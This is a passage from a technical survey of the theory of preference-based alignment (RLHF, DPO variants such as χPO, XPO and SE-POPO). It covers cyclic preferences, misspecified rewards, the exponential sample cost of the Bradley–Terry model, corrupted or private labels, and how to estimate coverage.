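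| Xie and colleagues, XPO | One policy close to the best penalized reward | Best KL-penalized policy | Bradley–Terry choices, bounded probability ratios | Small coverability | No, different sampling, and no bonus in the last round |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | Regret that grows as log T | Best KL-penalized policy | Bradley–Terry or general preferences | None, the method collects its own data | Yes, in a small simulation |

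### Choices that no reward can explain

Most of these theorems require the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference in their rewards. For responses a, b and c, the log-odds of a beating b and of b beating c must therefore add up to the log-odds of a beating c. If a beats b 67% of the time and b beats c 67% of the time, a should beat c 80% of the time, but raters' actual choices can contradict this prediction.

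People do not always choose this way. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky offered a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some participants chose the larger prize when two gambles were close in the series but the better odds when they were far apart, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants for this tendency, so the experiment shows that cycles can be systematic but not how common they are.

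Disagreement among raters can also produce a cycle in their combined preferences, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 67% of the time. The reward that best fits these choices depends on which pairs the developer collected. With only a–b and b–c comparisons, a gets the highest reward and the model predicts that it beats c 80% of the time, although it loses to c 67% of the time. With only b–c and c–a comparisons, b gets the highest reward. More comparisons of the same pairs would not reveal the mistake.

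Huang and colleagues therefore also study general preferences, where the probability that one response beats another can take any value. Without a reward there may be no best response, so they target the minimax winner, the policy whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. In the three-way cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against every opponent.

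They prove that single-policy guarantees are impossible for this target. Their example has one prompt and four responses, and in its simplest version the reference policy gives a and b half the time each. Raters are indifferent among a, b and c. Only the results for d differ between two possible worlds:

| | d against a | d against b | d against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | even | d always wins | d always loses |
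| World 2 | d always wins | even | d always wins |

In world 1 nothing beats a, and in world 2 nothing beats b, so each world has a minimax winner with a concentrability of only 2. But the data never contain d, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two worlds. Always answering a is safe in world 1 but loses every time to d in world 2, while always answering b does the reverse. The best compromise answers b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, and in either world some opponent still beats it 62.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure failure by the duality gap, which is twice the best opponent's margin of wins over losses. The gap is 0.5 for this compromise, and the lower bound in their theorem is 1/8. The printed proof omits policies that answer a or c between 25% and 50% of the time in total, but the same argument covers them.

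This example could not occur if preferences came from a reward, because a and b tie, so they would have the same reward and d would do equally well against both. A reward-based guarantee also requires less, because the learned policy only has to match a comparator that the data cover, whereas a minimax winner has to do well against every opponent, including those that the data do not cover. Wu and colleagues' result for general preferences does not conflict with this, because their KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference policy never gives.

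For general preferences, Huang and colleagues offer an iterative version of χPO. It first fits a model of the win rates to the comparisons. The policy then plays against itself for many rounds. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated margin against the current policy, and the update keeps the new policy close to both the reference policy and the previous one. The method returns the average of all the policies. With n comparisons and m unlabeled response pairs, its duality gap is, up to constants, at most

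s(C) + C × [V_max log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝓛|/δ)/√n]

for every C of 1 or more. Here 𝓛 is the class of win-rate models, and V_max limits the implicit rewards, as in χPO. The term s(C) is the advantage that the strongest opponent has over the strongest one whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most C. The guarantee is useful if the data cover some opponent that exploits the learned policy almost as well as any other could. This is more than single-policy coverage but less than coverage of every policy. In the example above, s(C) stays large because the data do not cover d.

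### A true reward outside the class

If realizability fails because the true reward or the target policy lies outside the class being searched, the reward error stops shrinking at some floor s, however many comparisons there are. The proof for χPO uses realizability only to bound the reward error on the data, so the rest of the argument still works with s in place of the estimation error. With unlimited data, the bound becomes a constant times

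s√C(π*) + βC(π*) + s²/β.

At the best β, this is proportional to s√C(π*), which equals 0.4 for s = 0.1 and a comparator with C(π*) = 16. The usual rule for β does harm here because it shrinks β as 1/√n while s stays fixed, so the last term grows. At s = 0.1, that term rises from 0.1 to 10 as β falls from 0.1 to 0.001. A developer with a large dataset and an imperfect reward class should therefore keep β higher than the theorem suggests.

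Linear methods can fail more severely. Suppose the only feature is length and raters have compared answers of length 0 and 1. The true reward is 0 at length 0 and 1 at length 1, but falls to −1 at length 3 because people dislike rambling. A linear model with a weight of 1 fits the data perfectly and predicts a reward of 3 at length 3. With v = 0, a negligible λ, and a margin of error f, the lower confidence bounds are 1 − f for length 1 and 3(1 − f) for length 3. The pessimistic rule therefore picks length 3 once f drops below 1. More of the same data would shrink the penalty without correcting the error, so the rule would approach greedy optimization of a wrong reward. χPO would avoid this failure if the reference policy never produced answers of length 3, because its coverage measure is based on responses instead of features.

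PEPO's theorem does not have this problem because it covers every possible policy over a finite table. A larger neural network may lower the floor s, but it also raises the complexity term log|Π|. According to Barla and colleagues, removing the realizability assumption from RPO and χPO is an open problem.

### The flat ends of the logistic curve

Raters reveal win probabilities, and the theorems need rewards. The slope of the logistic function,

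σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)),

determines how errors in one become errors in the other. It is 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.0066 at z = 5. Raising a lead from 5 to 6 changes the win rate from 99.3% to 99.8%, so a tiny error in the win rate can hide a large error in the reward. The proofs divide the first kind of error by the smallest slope to bound the second, and this produces the exponential factor.

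In the linear bound of Zhu and colleagues, if the feature norm times the parameter norm, LB, is 5, then 1/γ is about 150 and the required sample size contains a factor of 1/γ², or about 22,600. This factor may be too low, because rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by 10. The same paper's bound for rankings of several responses, split into pairs, uses the slope at 2LB, which gives a 1/γ of about 22,000 and a sample-size factor of about 485 million. The bounds for χPO and XPO contain e^(2R_max), so the required sample size contains e^(4R_max), which is also about 485 million at R_max = 5.

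Much of this comes from the proofs. The information one comparison gives about a lead is proportional to the slope at that lead. For large samples, measuring a lead of 5 therefore takes about 38 times as many comparisons as measuring a lead near zero to the same precision. The linear proof is more pessimistic because it combines the noisiest label, which occurs at a 50% win rate, with the flattest slope, which occurs near 0% or 100%, even though no single comparison has both.

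Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. Barla and colleagues credit Das and colleagues with the conjecture that offline methods cannot avoid it. An example shows why this might be true. Two good responses have rewards of 6 and 5, and raters have compared each only with a bad response of reward 0. Telling the good ones apart by two standard errors takes about 4,100 comparisons in total. If raters could compare them directly, the better one would win 73% of the time and about 15 comparisons would be enough, but an offline method cannot collect new comparisons. The example does not prove the conjecture, because if the reference policy gives both good responses often, its data will also include direct comparisons between them.

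Online methods can choose which responses to compare. Barla and colleagues describe one 2025 online result as moving the exponential factor into lower-order terms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove a bound with no exponential factor. Their method, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages. In each stage, one response comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed sampler. The sampler is the reference policy in the first stage and the previous stage's resulting policy after that. The training loss is DPO's plus a bonus for policies that could plausibly have a high win rate against the sampler.

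The proof has two parts. First, if a response's reward is at most 1 above the sampler's, its reward falls short of the best response's by at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate against the sampler. This bound has no exponential factor because the comparison avoids the upper end of the win-rate curve, where win rate barely changes with reward. Second, if the sampler is much worse than the best policy, the best policy beats it almost every time. A policy that nearly matches this win rate must have a clearly higher reward than the sampler, so each stage raises the sampler's reward by a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the sampler is good enough for the first part to apply.

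SE-POPO needs a number of samples proportional to dR_max⁷/ε², up to logarithms, to come within ε of the best reward. At R_max = 5, the factor R_max⁷ is about 78,000, far below the 485 million for XPO. But R_max⁷ is smaller than e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21, and e^(R_max) is closer to the factor by which flat comparisons actually increase the number of samples needed. The main theorem also assumes that the win probability is linear in d known features of the two responses. This differs from assuming a linear reward, because the logistic function that converts rewards into win probabilities is nonlinear. An appendix extends the result to more general classes.

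Chen and colleagues tested a simplified bonus on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, because the full version requires slow sampling during training. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.1% for SE-POPO, 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for iterative DPO. On held-out prompts, with the preference model used in training as the judge, the three methods were within one percentage point. A separate test compared two sources for the second response in iterative DPO. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate over the starting model rose from 86.8% to 89.4% when that response came from the reference policy, and from 87.0% to 91.2% when it came from the current policy. This fits the theory, since comparisons with the reference policy provide little information once the trained policy nearly always wins them. It is also evidence against the sampling rule of Wu and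 colleagues, which takes the second response from the reference policy throughout.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that also avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in win rates.

### Corrupted, private and dependent labels

The theorems also assume that each label is drawn from the choice model. Even accidental mislabeling distorts the estimated reward if it isn't corrected for. If raters press the wrong button 5% of the time, no win rate can exceed 95%, so no estimated difference in reward can exceed about 2.9.

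*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) analyzes two other sources of wrong labels, assuming linear rewards. The first is deliberate noise that protects raters' privacy. Before anyone else sees a rater's choice, a program flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1. A smaller ε means more privacy. The second is an adversary who inspects the data and changes up to a fraction α of the labels.

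Since the flip probability is known, the method can undo the privacy noise on average. It replaces a recorded label z, which is 0 or 1, with

c(z − 1/(1 + e^ε)), where c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, c is about 2.16, so a recorded 1 counts as 1.58 and a recorded 0 as −0.58. Averaged over the random flips, these values equal the original label. With a suitable λ, the gap of the pessimistic policy is then at most a constant times

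√(dκ) × [A√α/γ + (c/γ)√((d + log(1/δ))/n)],

where κ measures coverage. Privacy multiplies the second term by c, which at ε = 1 means about 4.7 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

The first term does not shrink with more data. The adversary can shift the gradient of the loss only through a share α of the comparisons, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift along any direction is at most √α times the root mean square feature difference in that direction. Dividing by the slope γ converts this shift into a reward error. With α = 1% and 1/γ = 150, the term is 15 before the other factors, which is more than the largest possible difference of 10 between rewards that range from −5 to 5. The true error may be smaller, but some is unavoidable. An adversary who controls 1% of the labels can turn a 99.3% win rate into 100%, and the fitted reward difference is then limited only by the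 bound on the parameters.

The factor A is 1 if the adversary acts before the privacy noise and c if the adversary acts afterwards, because the correction then magnifies each false label. Zhou and colleagues also saw this difference in experiments with GPT2-large. If the comparisons vary enough in every feature direction, the bias grows with α instead of √α. For DPO, Zhou and colleagues prove a similar bound, but with the worst κ over the whole policy class. SquareχPO extends this kind of analysis beyond linear models.

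Dependence between labels reduces the amount of evidence without biasing it. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the errors of any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, then 60,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 10,000 independent ones. The bounds would still be calculated as if all 60,000 were independent.

### Coverage that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate the coverage number of the best policy, because nobody knows which policy is best. The calculation is more feasible for a comparator that a developer can sample from, but how feasible depends on the coverage measure.

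For linear rewards, the calculation is practical. The κ of Zhou and colleagues is the relative condition number, which compares two groups of feature differences. The first group contains differences between the comparator's responses and the reference policy's, and the second contains differences between pairs of responses drawn from the model that wrote the data. κ is the largest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the mean squared difference in the first group to that in the second. A developer can estimate both mean squared differences from samples, at least when the features are fixed and the samples far outnumber them.

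Coverage of whole responses is much harder to estimate. χPO's measure C(π) is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, and a few rare responses can dominate it. If a policy has a KL divergence of 10 from the reference policy (0.05 per token over 200 tokens) and log(π/π_ref) is normally distributed over the policy's responses, C(π) is e^20, or about 485 million. Half of that average comes from responses that appear about once in 250,000 samples. A developer who draws 1,000 responses will usually see none of them and get an estimate that is far too low. For datasets such as UltraFeedback, the calculation is impossible without GPT-4's probabilities.

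Best-of-N sampling from the reference policy is a useful exception because its coverage number is at most N. However, a guarantee relative to best-of-N does not extend to comparisons with better policies.

The other option is to collect data that improve coverage. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random for rating can leave a constant gap. Its method selects the prompts instead, and the gap shrinks as 1/√T with T samples. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and Saha, 2024) combines an existing dataset with online exploration. It proves that this combination relaxes the coverage condition on the dataset and needs fewer new comparisons than exploration alone, with matching lower bounds. New data do not always help. Xie and colleagues note that their example of online DPO failing for a time exponential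 in 1/β also applies to iterative DPO, despite its larger batches.
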